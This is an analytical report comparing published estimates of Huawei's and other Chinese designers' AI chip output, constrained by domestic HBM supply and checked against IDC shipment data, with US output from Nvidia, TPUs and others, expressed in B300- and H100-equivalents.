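| 2030 | Chinese HBM after an optimistic expansion | 12–18 million | 4.8–7.8 million |

In the 2028 projection, CXMT devotes 55,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's share of that memory falls to 65% as Cambricon, Alibaba and others make more chips. Huawei's output would then be about 1% of Nvidia's.

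Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The chips it makes with Chinese HBM would match the bandwidth of 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's total.

The smuggling scenario tests whether illicit memory could close the gap, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and China's output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

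China might not be able to make enough logic dies to use that much memory either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to be making the Ascend 960 in 2028, and it would take about 11 million of them to provide 11 million H100-equivalents. If each contained twice as much silicon as an Ascend 950, Huawei would need about 73,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield. That is nearly all the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2027.

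The 2030 figure is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies will process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It cites other estimates of national capacity of 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the result to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also assumes that by 2030 Huawei will be selling a chip called the Ascend 980, with 16 PFLOPS in FP4 and 384 GB of memory. Huawei has not published specifications for it, so these figures are guesses. On these assumptions, output in 2030 would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028.

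All these projections assume that memory remains the limit. If logic or packaging runs out first, Epoch AI's figures are upper bounds on what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience in packaging, so low yield on large packages seems a more likely problem than a shortage of assembly lines. Each extra die or memory stack in a package adds a chance of failure, and a failed package wastes all the parts inside it.

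### Why more memory is not enough

Epoch AI treats the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM as the product of two factors. The first is how much usable memory each company has after manufacturing losses, and the second is how much computing power each company builds per gigabyte of that memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
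| Arithmetic per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total arithmetic | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The 200-fold gap for 2026 is larger than the 25-fold gap in Epoch AI's main estimate because the 200-fold figure excludes the 950PR and every chip with foreign memory.

Memory explains most of the gap in 2026. By 2028, CXMT's expansion and better yields narrow the memory gap to a factor of 11, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia moves to much faster chips. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028 and used it the same way as before, Nvidia would still produce about nine times as much computing power.

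Part of that ninefold lead comes from Huawei's design choices. The 96 GB 950DT has about 10 TFLOPS of FP8 speed per gigabyte of memory. Its successor, the 960DT, has twice the speed but three times the memory, so the ratio falls to about 7. This drop widens Nvidia's lead by a factor of 1.5, and Nvidia's faster chips widen it by a further factor of more than 2.

Huawei could reverse this by putting 144 GB of memory on each chip instead of 288 GB. The same HBM supply would then be enough for twice as many 960DTs, but each would be worse at tasks that need a lot of memory, and Huawei would need twice as many logic dies. Epoch AI thinks this could move the bottleneck from memory to SMIC.

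Nvidia faces the same trade-off. According to early reports, Rubin Ultra, its planned chip for 2028, would have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia has since considered versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia chose 1 TB instead, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead over Huawei would be much smaller.

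### Huawei's faster roadmap

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of its next AI chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that David Wang, one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third. Huawei's roadmap from a year earlier gave a single launch date for the 960 series.

| Chip | Roadmap of September 2025 | Roadmap of September 2026 |
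|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | fourth quarter of 2027 | first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | fourth quarter of 2027 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | fourth quarter of 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | not included | 2029 |

The change in speed depends on the number format. 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, describes a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s that reaches 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, or about 2 PFLOPS per chip, the same as in the old roadmap. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR is twice as fast as expected in FP4. The old roadmap implied 4 PFLOPS in that format, so the new figure should be about 8 PFLOPS.

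A week after the announcement, Somala and Bye put the planned improvement over two generations at seven times, up from four times in the original plan. They attribute the gain to an architecture that does more low-precision calculations with the same amount of silicon. If the sevenfold gain refers to FP4, the 970 would reach about 14 PFLOPS in 2028, and the 16 PFLOPS for the 980 in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario would be too low for FP4. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and total output through 2030.

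An earlier launch of the 960DT does not raise Q, because the chip needs more HBM, the scarcest component, for the same amount of arithmetic. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian hardware news article. One 960DT therefore uses as much HBM as three 96 GB 950DTs but does only as much arithmetic as two.

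This could matter a lot in 2027. If CXMT expands at a steady pace and its yields do not improve, Epoch AI's inputs imply that Huawei will get about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM as in 2026. It could use that memory in two ways:

- about 800,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs, worth about 400,000 H100-equivalents in FP8
- about 270,000 960DTs, worth about 270,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 380,000 H100-equivalents from chips with foreign memory. Growth in Chinese HBM output may therefore do little more in 2027 than replace the exhausted stockpile of foreign memory, unless yields improve quickly or smuggling increases.

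The 960PR could add more. If it also uses memory other than HBM, and Huawei makes 750,000 of them, as it planned for the 950PR, they would amount to about 760,000 H100-equivalents in FP8. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028. Epoch AI leaves chips without HBM out of its longer projections because it saw no sign in Huawei's plans that the company would keep using slower memory. That assumption is less safe now that Huawei has split the 960 into PR and DT versions, as it did with the 950.

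Huawei is still short of parts and told customers that this was why it raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times. Wang also announced that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its large linked systems, up from more than 300 a year earlier. He did not break the total down by system or say how many chips each contains, so the total can't be used to confirm or rule out an output of 1.5 million.

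Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another to fit more transistors into the same area. Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip to use it until 2030. It could make each chip much faster, but it would also use more dies, so SMIC's yields would matter again.

Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. For dies of 800 square millimeters, only about 1% of stacks would. These figures assume that Huawei bonds the dies without testing them first. Some bonding machines can pick out working dies and stack only those, which would avoid most of that loss. Huawei would still need two good dies for each stack, and the bonding itself can fail.

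## Published estimates in one unit

Published estimates of China's AI chip output are given in chips, dies, dollars and H100-equivalents. The table below converts them to B300-equivalents by TPP, counting five Ascend 910Cs or 7.5 Ascend 950s as one B300. In FP8, each TPP figure would be 1.5 times as high.

Bloomberg's figures describe Huawei's production plans and come from unnamed people cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000, including imported and smuggled chips but not rented ones. He expected about 60% of the total to be legally imported Nvidia H200s and about a quarter to be domestically produced Ascends. The table includes only the Ascends, about 80,000 B300-equivalents.

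| Estimate | Published | Covers | Measure | Method | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Huawei | TPP | government assessment | 40,000 | | |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | Huawei | TPP | leaked production plans | 95,000 | 160,000 | |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Huawei | TPP | model of logic and memory supply | 146,000 | 62,000 | |
| Adamson and colleagues | October 2025 | all Chinese designers | TPP | average of the two rows above, times 1.5 | | 167,000 | |
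| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | December 2025 | Huawei | TPP | assumed chip counts | 80,000 | 167,000 | 267,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | December 2025 | Huawei | TPP | assumed chip counts | 160,000 | 333,000 | 533,000 |
| Grunewald | early 2026 | domestically made Ascends | his own conversion | forecast by source of supply | | 80,000 | |
| Huawei's $12 billion revenue forecast | spring 2026 | Huawei | TPP | revenue divided by the price of each model | | 190,000 | |
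| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei | TPP | memory supply and Huawei's 950PR target | | 230,000 | |

### The Institute for Progress's review

Adamson and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output from SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Commerce Department. The estimates ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents. The lowest is based on the Commerce Department's forecast that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, with each counted as a 910C. The highest is based on SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 Ascends.

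The paper cites only two estimates for 2026, and they measure different things. SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to cut Huawei's output by more than half, to the equivalent of about 310,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and as many as 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Cs, which appears to be the source of the paper's figure of 160,000 B300-equivalents. That figure treats the top of a production target as a forecast and assumes that Huawei can find memory for every die, which SemiAnalysis doubted. The 600,000 910Cs alone would be equivalent to only 120,000 B300s.

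Adamson and colleagues averaged the two figures to get 111,000, then multiplied by 1.5 to include other Chinese designers, which gave a national total of 167,000. There is no particular reason to expect the true figure to lie halfway between a supply forecast and a company's maximum target.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' two cases

The Council on Foreign Relations assumed its own chip counts for Huawei and calculated the resulting computing power. In its median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles these to 800,000, 2 million and 4 million. Both cases assume that Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. The number of chips grows fivefold from 2025 to 2027, but their total computing power grows only 3.3-fold because a 950 has a third less TPP than a 910C.

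The high case used a deliberately generous figure for 2025, twice Huawei's reported target and four times the Commerce Department's estimate, to show that Huawei would stay far behind Nvidia even then. IDC later counted 812,000 chips, slightly more than the high case assumed, but some of these were older 910Bs. If the mix of models was the one SemiAnalysis expected, the chips were worth about 147,000 B300s, compared with 160,000 in the high case and 80,000 in the median case.

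The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was a quarter of IDC's count. The department may have counted only what Chinese factories could make without the dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, which could explain part of the difference.

The council's figures for 2027 also predate Huawei's faster roadmap. Four million chips that included some Ascend 960s would equal more than 533,000 B300s, though the 960DT's large memory would make it harder to produce four million.

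### Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026

The best test of the 2026 forecasts is an IDC report that Reuters saw in October. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China from January to June, or 28% of the market, which implies a total of about 2 million accelerators. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier.

The next table shows how many chips Huawei would have to ship in the second half for each forecast to come true.

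| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips in the year | Needed in the second half | Change from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | about 310,000 | none, already exceeded | |
| Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies | 800,000 | 228,000 | 60% lower |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 1 million | 428,000 | 25% lower |
| Huawei's revenue forecast | 1.23 million | 658,000 | 15% higher |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 928,000 | 62% higher |
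| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 2 million | 1.43 million | 150% higher |

Epoch AI's estimate requires a large increase in shipments, but Huawei managed a similar one in 2025. It shipped a little over 300,000 chips in the first half of that year and therefore about 500,000 in the second, roughly two-thirds more. If shipments rose by two-thirds again in the second half of 2026, the year's total would be about 1.5 million, compared with about 1.14 million if they stayed level.

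The pattern may not repeat, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out. But the 950PR doesn't depend on that stockpile, and its production was still new in the first half of the year. A total between 1.14 and 1.5 million seems most likely. With Epoch AI's mix of models, that would be 175,000 to 230,000 B300-equivalents in TPP.

The forecasts at the bottom of the range now look too low. Huawei's first-half shipments were equivalent to about 76,000 B300s if they were all 950PRs, or 114,000 if they were all 910Cs. Grunewald expected domestically made Ascends to provide the equivalent of about 80,000 B300s in the whole year. The first-half figure would be lower if many of the chips were 910Bs, but IDC's published totals do not separate the models.

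Shipments also differ from output. Huawei probably made some of the chips it shipped in early 2026 in 2025, and some that it finished in June would have reached customers in July. IDC's figures cover only the Chinese market, so they leave out any Ascends that Huawei installed abroad.

### Output of firms other than Huawei

IDC's figures also provide a check on the multiplier of 1.5 that Adamson and colleagues used to account for the rest of the industry. They took it from a Bernstein estimate that all other Chinese designers together produced half as much as Huawei in 2025. They describe this as half of Huawei's "volume" in one place and half of its computing power in another. If the other companies' chips are weaker than Huawei's, half the volume would provide less than half the computing power.

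The 2025 figures below come from a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). The 2026 figures, except Huawei's and Nvidia's, are calculated from rounded market shares, so each could be off by about 10,000 chips.

| Company | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
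| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 678,000 |

T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped 71% as many chips as Huawei in 2025 and about 67% as many in the first half of 2026. As a group, they have roughly kept pace with Huawei, although T-Head has grown more slowly than the others.

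This covers only part of the industry, because IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers. In 2025, the Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped a combined 838,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei. In the first half of 2026, AMD and the six smaller Chinese companies shared the remaining 19% of the market. If half of that was Chinese, the companies other than Huawei again shipped about as many chips as Huawei.

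AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment group's summary of the IDC report, puts the market at 2.008 million chips, of which 1.016 million were not GPUs. It attributes 95% of the non-GPU chips to Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. That would be about 965,000 chips, but the four companies' market shares imply only about 880,000. Rounding cannot explain a difference that large, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If the error is in the shares, Huawei's competitors are slightly larger than the table shows.

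Other sources imply a range of multipliers:

| Basis | Multiplier | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 80% share for Huawei | 1.25 | computing power |
| TrendForce's shares for 2026 | at least 1.4 | AI server market |
| Bernstein, used by Adamson and colleagues | 1.5 | volume or computing power, 2025 |
| Bernstein's projected shares for 2026 | 1.6 | AI chip market |
| IDC, first half of 2026, four largest competitors | 1.67 | number of chips |
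| IDC, all of 2025 | 2.0 | number of chips |

The TrendForce figure comes from Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. TrendForce expects chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, and chips designed by Chinese internet companies to have another 23%. Even if Huawei had the entire 56%, the national total would be 1.4 times Huawei's share. Bernstein's 1.6 is the ratio of the shares TMTPost reported, 80% for all Chinese companies and 50% for Huawei.

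These market shares are only a rough guide to computing power. TrendForce and IDC seem to be measuring different markets, since TrendForce gives foreign suppliers a 34% share in 2025, while IDC gives Nvidia and AMD 59%.

The multiplier of 1.5 is still reasonable. If Chinese designers other than Huawei ship as many chips as Huawei does, their chips need to be half as powerful on average for 1.5 to be right. Epoch AI's figure of 80% for Huawei's share of computing power would require them to be only a quarter as powerful. Huawei's move from the 910C to the 950 also lowers the TPP of its average chip, which increases its competitors' share of computing power.

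Most of the error in the figure of 167,000 therefore comes from Huawei's output. Applying the same multiplier to the shipment-based range of 175,000 to 230,000 gives a national total of about 260,000 to 350,000 B300-equivalents, or 1.6 to 2.1 times the 167,000 figure.

### Comparing revenue with chip counts

As another check, Huawei's $12 billion revenue forecast for 2026 works out to an average of only $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

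The cheaper models explain most of the gap between that average and the $20,000 assumed for a 950DT. At Chan and colleagues' spring prices for the 950PR and 910C, Epoch AI's mix of chips would sell for about $17 billion, or $11,400 each. This doesn't explain why Huawei expected $5 billion less.

The late launch of the 950DT could explain much of it. If Huawei received four-fifths of the $6.4 billion for those chips in 2027, its revenue for 2026 would be about $12 billion. But some payments for chips made in late 2025 would also have arrived in 2026, so the net effect is probably smaller.

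Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud service could account for the whole $5 billion only if it kept about 450,000 of them, or 30% of its output. Whether that is plausible depends on what Huawei charged in 2025, when it earned $7.5 billion and shipped 812,000 chips. At $10,000 per 910C, the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis expected would have brought in $6.5 billion. That would leave about $6,000 for each of the other chips, so Huawei could have kept few for itself. At the market price of $13,400 that Reuters reported for early 2026, $7.5 billion would have paid for only about 560,000 chips, and Huawei could have kept as many as 250,000. But resellers may keep part of that market price, so Huawei's revenue per chip was probably lower.

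The last possibility is that 1.5 million is too high. IDC's data allow for a moderate error but not a large one. If Huawei ships 1.14 million chips in 2026, $12 billion works out to about $10,500 each, close to the spring prices. An average of $20,000 would mean sales of 600,000 chips for the whole year, and Huawei had almost reached that number by the end of June.

The average is thus low mainly because of cheaper models, and timing and a somewhat high chip count most likely explain the rest of the gap. An analyst converting Huawei's 2026 revenue into chips should use an average price of roughly $8,000 to $10,500.

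### Interests and methods

Several of these estimates come from people with a position on export controls. Adamson and colleagues and the Council on Foreign Relations both argue for keeping or tightening the controls. Low Chinese output helps their case because it suggests that the controls are working and that Huawei could not replace the chips Nvidia is barred from selling. The Commerce Department administers the controls. High Chinese output helps Nvidia's case against the restrictions. Jensen Huang says they force the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei, which is more persuasive if Huawei can supply that market.

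The council partly guarded against this bias by testing a case unfavorable to its own conclusion. Adamson and colleagues used other organizations' numbers, including the highest available for 2025, but their 2026 average gave a SemiAnalysis forecast the same weight as the other estimates, and Huawei exceeded that forecast within six months.

Huawei is the source of the revenue forecast, the 750,000 target for the 950PR and, indirectly, the leaked production plans. One of its chairmen, Eric Xu, has claimed that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But by IDC's figures, Nvidia shipped almost a fifth more chips there than Huawei in the first half of 2026. Xu spoke in September, so his claim could be true of more recent months.

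Companies' targets have been both too high and too low. Cambricon shipped 116,000 chips in 2025 instead of the expected 142,000, and in the first half of 2026 it shipped about a fifth of its target for the year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to make 300,000 to 400,000 chips in 2025, but IDC counted more than twice as many.

IDC's shipment counts are the best evidence for past periods because they do not depend on guesses about yield, memory or price. Their main weakness is that they count every chip equally, regardless of how powerful it is.

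Models of component supply are more informative about future output than targets are, but they can fail when a chip designer works around a shortage. SemiAnalysis predicted 805,000 Ascend shipments for 2025, within 1% of IDC's figure. Its forecast for 2026 was far too low, probably because it did not account for the 950PR. Epoch AI had the advantage of writing after Huawei had started making that chip, and its estimate fits the shipments so far. But half of its total is Huawei's target, so its agreement with Huawei's reported shipping plan is not independent confirmation.

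## The US figure on the other side of the comparison

Analysts who say that the United States has 25 or 31 times as much AI computing power as China may be counting Nvidia's chips alone, the chips of all US designers, the chips that American companies buy, or the chips in data centers in the United States. None of these counts is limited to chips made in America. TSMC makes nearly all of the chips in Taiwan, although it has begun producing some Blackwells in Arizona.

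Adamson and colleagues projected US output for 2026 in enough detail to compare the definitions. For the definition based on location, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The table applies that share to the 2026 projection. It then divides each US figure by the paper's estimate of 167,000 B300-equivalents for all Chinese designers.

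| What counts as "the US" | B300-equivalents in 2026 | Multiple of Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | 4.34 million | 26 |
| Chips from all US designers | 6.89 million | 41 |
| Chips bought by US companies (75%) | 5.17 million | 31 |
| Chips located in the US (72%) | 4.96 million | 30 |

The output of all US designers is the closest match to Chinese output, because both are defined by who designed the chips. On that basis, the projected gap was 41-fold. The better-known 31-fold gap is between the amounts that buyers in each country would obtain.

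### From Nvidia's revenue to 6.89 million

Like the spending method for China, the US estimate for 2025 starts from an amount of money, in this case Nvidia's expected revenue from data center computing in its 2026 fiscal year (February 2025 to January 2026). Only half of the year's results were out, so Adamson and colleagues assumed that data center computing would keep its first-half share of Nvidia's total revenue, about 75%. Analysts expected total revenue of $206.6 billion, which put data center computing at $154.7 billion.

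They then converted the revenue into chips and the chips into computing power:

1. Blackwells reportedly made up 80% of Nvidia's sales, and H100s most of the rest.
2. At an average price of $45,796 for a Blackwell, $154.7 billion corresponds to 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s.
3. The average Blackwell has a TPP of 42,667 and the H100 about 15,800, so the chips have a combined TPP of about 138 billion.
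4. Dividing by the B300's TPP of 60,000 gives 2.31 million B300-equivalents.

Adamson and colleagues used packaging capacity to extend the estimate to other US designers. Almost all US AI chips go through CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, and Nvidia had 63% of CoWoS capacity. Dividing Nvidia's 2.31 million B300-equivalents by 0.63 gives 3.67 million for all US designers in 2025. This assumes that chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel have as much TPP per unit of packaging capacity as Nvidia's. That may overstate the other designers' output, because a third of the B300's TPP comes from its unusually fast FP4 mode.

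The 2.31 million figure is probably somewhat low for Nvidia. The average Blackwell weights the B100, B200 and B300 equally, although the B100 has less than half the B300's TPP. If Nvidia sold only B200s and B300s, in equal numbers and at the same average price, the result would be about 2.7 million. Epoch AI also puts Nvidia's 2025 sales at 4.5 million chips, a fifth more than the 3.7 million in this calculation, though some of the extra chips may be weaker models.

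These errors are small compared with those in the Chinese estimate. Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter, while the revenue figure for Huawei's AI chips comes from unnamed sources.

The 2026 projection is based on growth in the stock of chips rather than on revenue. Adamson and colleagues estimated that the Nvidia chips in service at the end of 2025 would amount to 3.34 million B300-equivalents and assumed that this stock would grow 2.3-fold in a year, to 7.68 million. The difference, 4.34 million, is Nvidia's projected output for 2026, and dividing by 0.63 again gives 6.89 million for all US designers.

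The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If Nvidia's stock grew as fast in 2026, its output would be 5.3 million B300-equivalents and the US total would be 8.5 million, almost a quarter higher.

### The 31-fold gap and its range

Adamson and colleagues assume that American buyers get 75% of the US chips that do not go to China and buyers in partner countries get 25%, in line with recent trends. Without exports or smuggling, US buyers would therefore get 5.17 million B300-equivalents in 2026, about 31 times China's 167,000.

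The split has only a modest effect on the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of computing power goes to the United States and about 10% to China. With those figures, the United States gets 80% of the computing power that does not go to China, and the gap would be 33 instead of 31.

Smuggling matters far more. The paper cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If they were all H100s, they were equivalent to 37,000 B300s, or 4% of US output that year. The same share of US output in 2026 would be 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than the paper's forecast of 167,000 for all Chinese designers. Together they would give China 443,000, and the US advantage would fall from 31-fold to between 11- and 12-fold.

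The result also depends on the number format. In its December 2025 report on Hopper chips, the Institute for Progress (IFP) put the gap without exports or smuggling at 21 to 49 times. Chinese output is about 1.5 times as high when measured in FP8 rather than TPP, so the gap falls to roughly 21 times. The gap is larger in FP4 because the 910C cannot run that format.

### Newer figures for 2026

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly B300s and Rubins, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That is about 26 times Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI rounds to 25, and puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's total, a gap of about 17 times.

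This ratio resembles the 31-fold estimate, but the two measure different things. Epoch AI compares two companies and counts all of Nvidia's chips, including those sold outside the United States. Adamson and colleagues compare buyers in two countries. If they had compared Nvidia with Huawei, using their average of 111,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei, they would have found a 39-fold gap.

The units differ too. Epoch AI's 23 million H100-equivalents convert to about 9.2 million B300-equivalents in FP8. Converting to TPP requires the mix of chips, which can be estimated from the totals. If Nvidia made only B300s and Rubins, about 4.6 million B300s and 1.3 million Rubins would match both the 5.9 million chips and the 23 million H100-equivalents. In TPP, a Rubin at its training speed equals about 2.3 B300s, so the total is about 7.6 million B300-equivalents.

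Nvidia alone would therefore produce more in 2026 than Adamson and colleagues projected for all US designers, partly because the 2.3-fold growth rate did not include the effect of Rubin.

Other US designers are also growing quickly. Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to produce, are the largest example for which recent figures exist. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. The third-quarter shipments had more than twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

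The full US total for 2026 is still uncertain. If Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents again make up 63% of the total, all US designers will produce about 36.5 million. A more cautious estimate adds only TPUs to Nvidia's figure, leaving out Amazon and AMD. If TPU shipments in the first quarter matched those in the second, and shipments in the fourth match those in the third, TPUs would add about 6 million, for a total of 29 million.

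The next table divides 75% of each US total by the range for all Chinese designers implied by Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026. That range is 260,000 to 350,000 B300-equivalents in TPP and about 1.5 times as high in FP8.

| US output in 2026 | Gap in TPP | Gap in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has 63% of the US total | 26 to 35 | 21 to 28 |
| Nvidia and Google's TPUs only | 20 to 27 | 17 to 22 |

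The estimated 31-fold gap has proved more accurate than the output estimates behind it. Adamson and colleagues underestimated Chinese output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and US output by a factor of up to about 1.8, so the two errors mostly cancel. Correcting only the Chinese figure would give a gap of 15- to 20-fold, which is too small unless US output is close to the old projection.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

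Chips already in service can count toward different countries depending on whether they are assigned by ownership, location or use. If a Chinese company rents chips in an American company's data center in Malaysia, those chips are American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates ownership from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. The largest owners of Nvidia chips are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI assigns custom chips to the company that commissioned them, so all TPUs count as Google's. It plans to revisit this because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

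It also assigns every Ascend chip to Chinese customers, since it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad. Huawei Cloud's new service outside China does not necessarily change that, because chips that Huawei keeps and rents out remain Chinese-owned even when the data center and the customer are elsewhere.

Some comparisons use electricity instead of chips, which makes the countries look much closer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts US data center capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China's at more than 24 gigawatts, a ratio of about 2.3. But those totals include ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software, and a megawatt of Ascends provides less computing power than a megawatt of Blackwells.

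### Output and installed stock

When yearly output grows quickly, most of the installed stock is recent. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If output grows steadily at that rate, the latest year accounts for 60% of everything produced to date.

The stock itself has grown even faster over a longer period, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That period includes the surge of 2023.

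A rough comparison of chip stocks can start with Chinese output from 2024 to 2026. Most of the 507,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 were 910Bs. A 910B has about half the computing power of a 910C, so ten 910Bs equal one B300 in TPP. The national figures below are Huawei's output multiplied by 1.5 to include other designers, the same multiplier used for 2026.

| Year | Huawei, B300-equivalents in TPP | All Chinese designers |
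|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| 2025 | 147,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 | 175,000–230,000 | 260,000–350,000 |
| Total | 370,000–430,000 | 560,000–640,000 |

Sales estimates roughly confirm the Huawei column. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Those chips equal about 240,000 B300s. The table has 197,000 by the end of 2025, and the remaining 43,000 is plausible for one quarter.

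For the United States, the calculation starts from the 3.34 million B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Adamson and colleagues expected to be in service at the end of 2025. Adding their own projection for 2026 gives 7.68 million, and adding the 7.6 million derived from Epoch AI's newer estimate gives about 11 million. Dividing by 0.63 brings in other US designers, and taking 72% leaves the chips located in the United States:

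- With the older projection, the US stock at the end of 2026 is 8.8 million B300-equivalents, or 14 to 16 times China's output over the three years.
- With the newer estimate, it is 12.5 million, or 20 to 22 times.

These totals don't subtract chips that have worn out or been replaced, but Adamson and colleagues think doing so would change the US figure by only a few percent. The totals also include every chip made by December as if it were installed, although new chips can take months to reach a working data center.

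For 2026 output alone, the newer estimate and the same 72% share give a 25- to 34-fold gap. The gap in stock is smaller because US output has recently grown faster than China's. On these figures, Nvidia's output more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while Chinese output rose by 20% to 60%. If those rates continued, the gap in stock would keep widening toward the gap in output. Nvidia's output probably less than tripled, though, because the 2025 figure is likely too low.

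### Imported chips in China's stock

China's installed stock also includes imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so the gap in total computing power is smaller than the gap in domestic output. Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of the world's computing power since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. This ratio of about seven to one is a third to a half of the gap calculated from Chinese output. In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues cited an estimate that the US had a fivefold advantage in AI supercomputing capacity.

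Imports were important even while Huawei still had dies from TSMC. The chips smugglers are thought to have brought in during 2024 had about three-quarters as much computing power as all the Ascends shipped that year. If the 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026 were all H200s, their total TPP was equivalent to about 180,000 B300s, compared with 76,000 to 114,000 for Huawei's chips.

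Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips add up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's total. Most of this comes from domestic companies and from foreign data centers that Chinese users access through the cloud.

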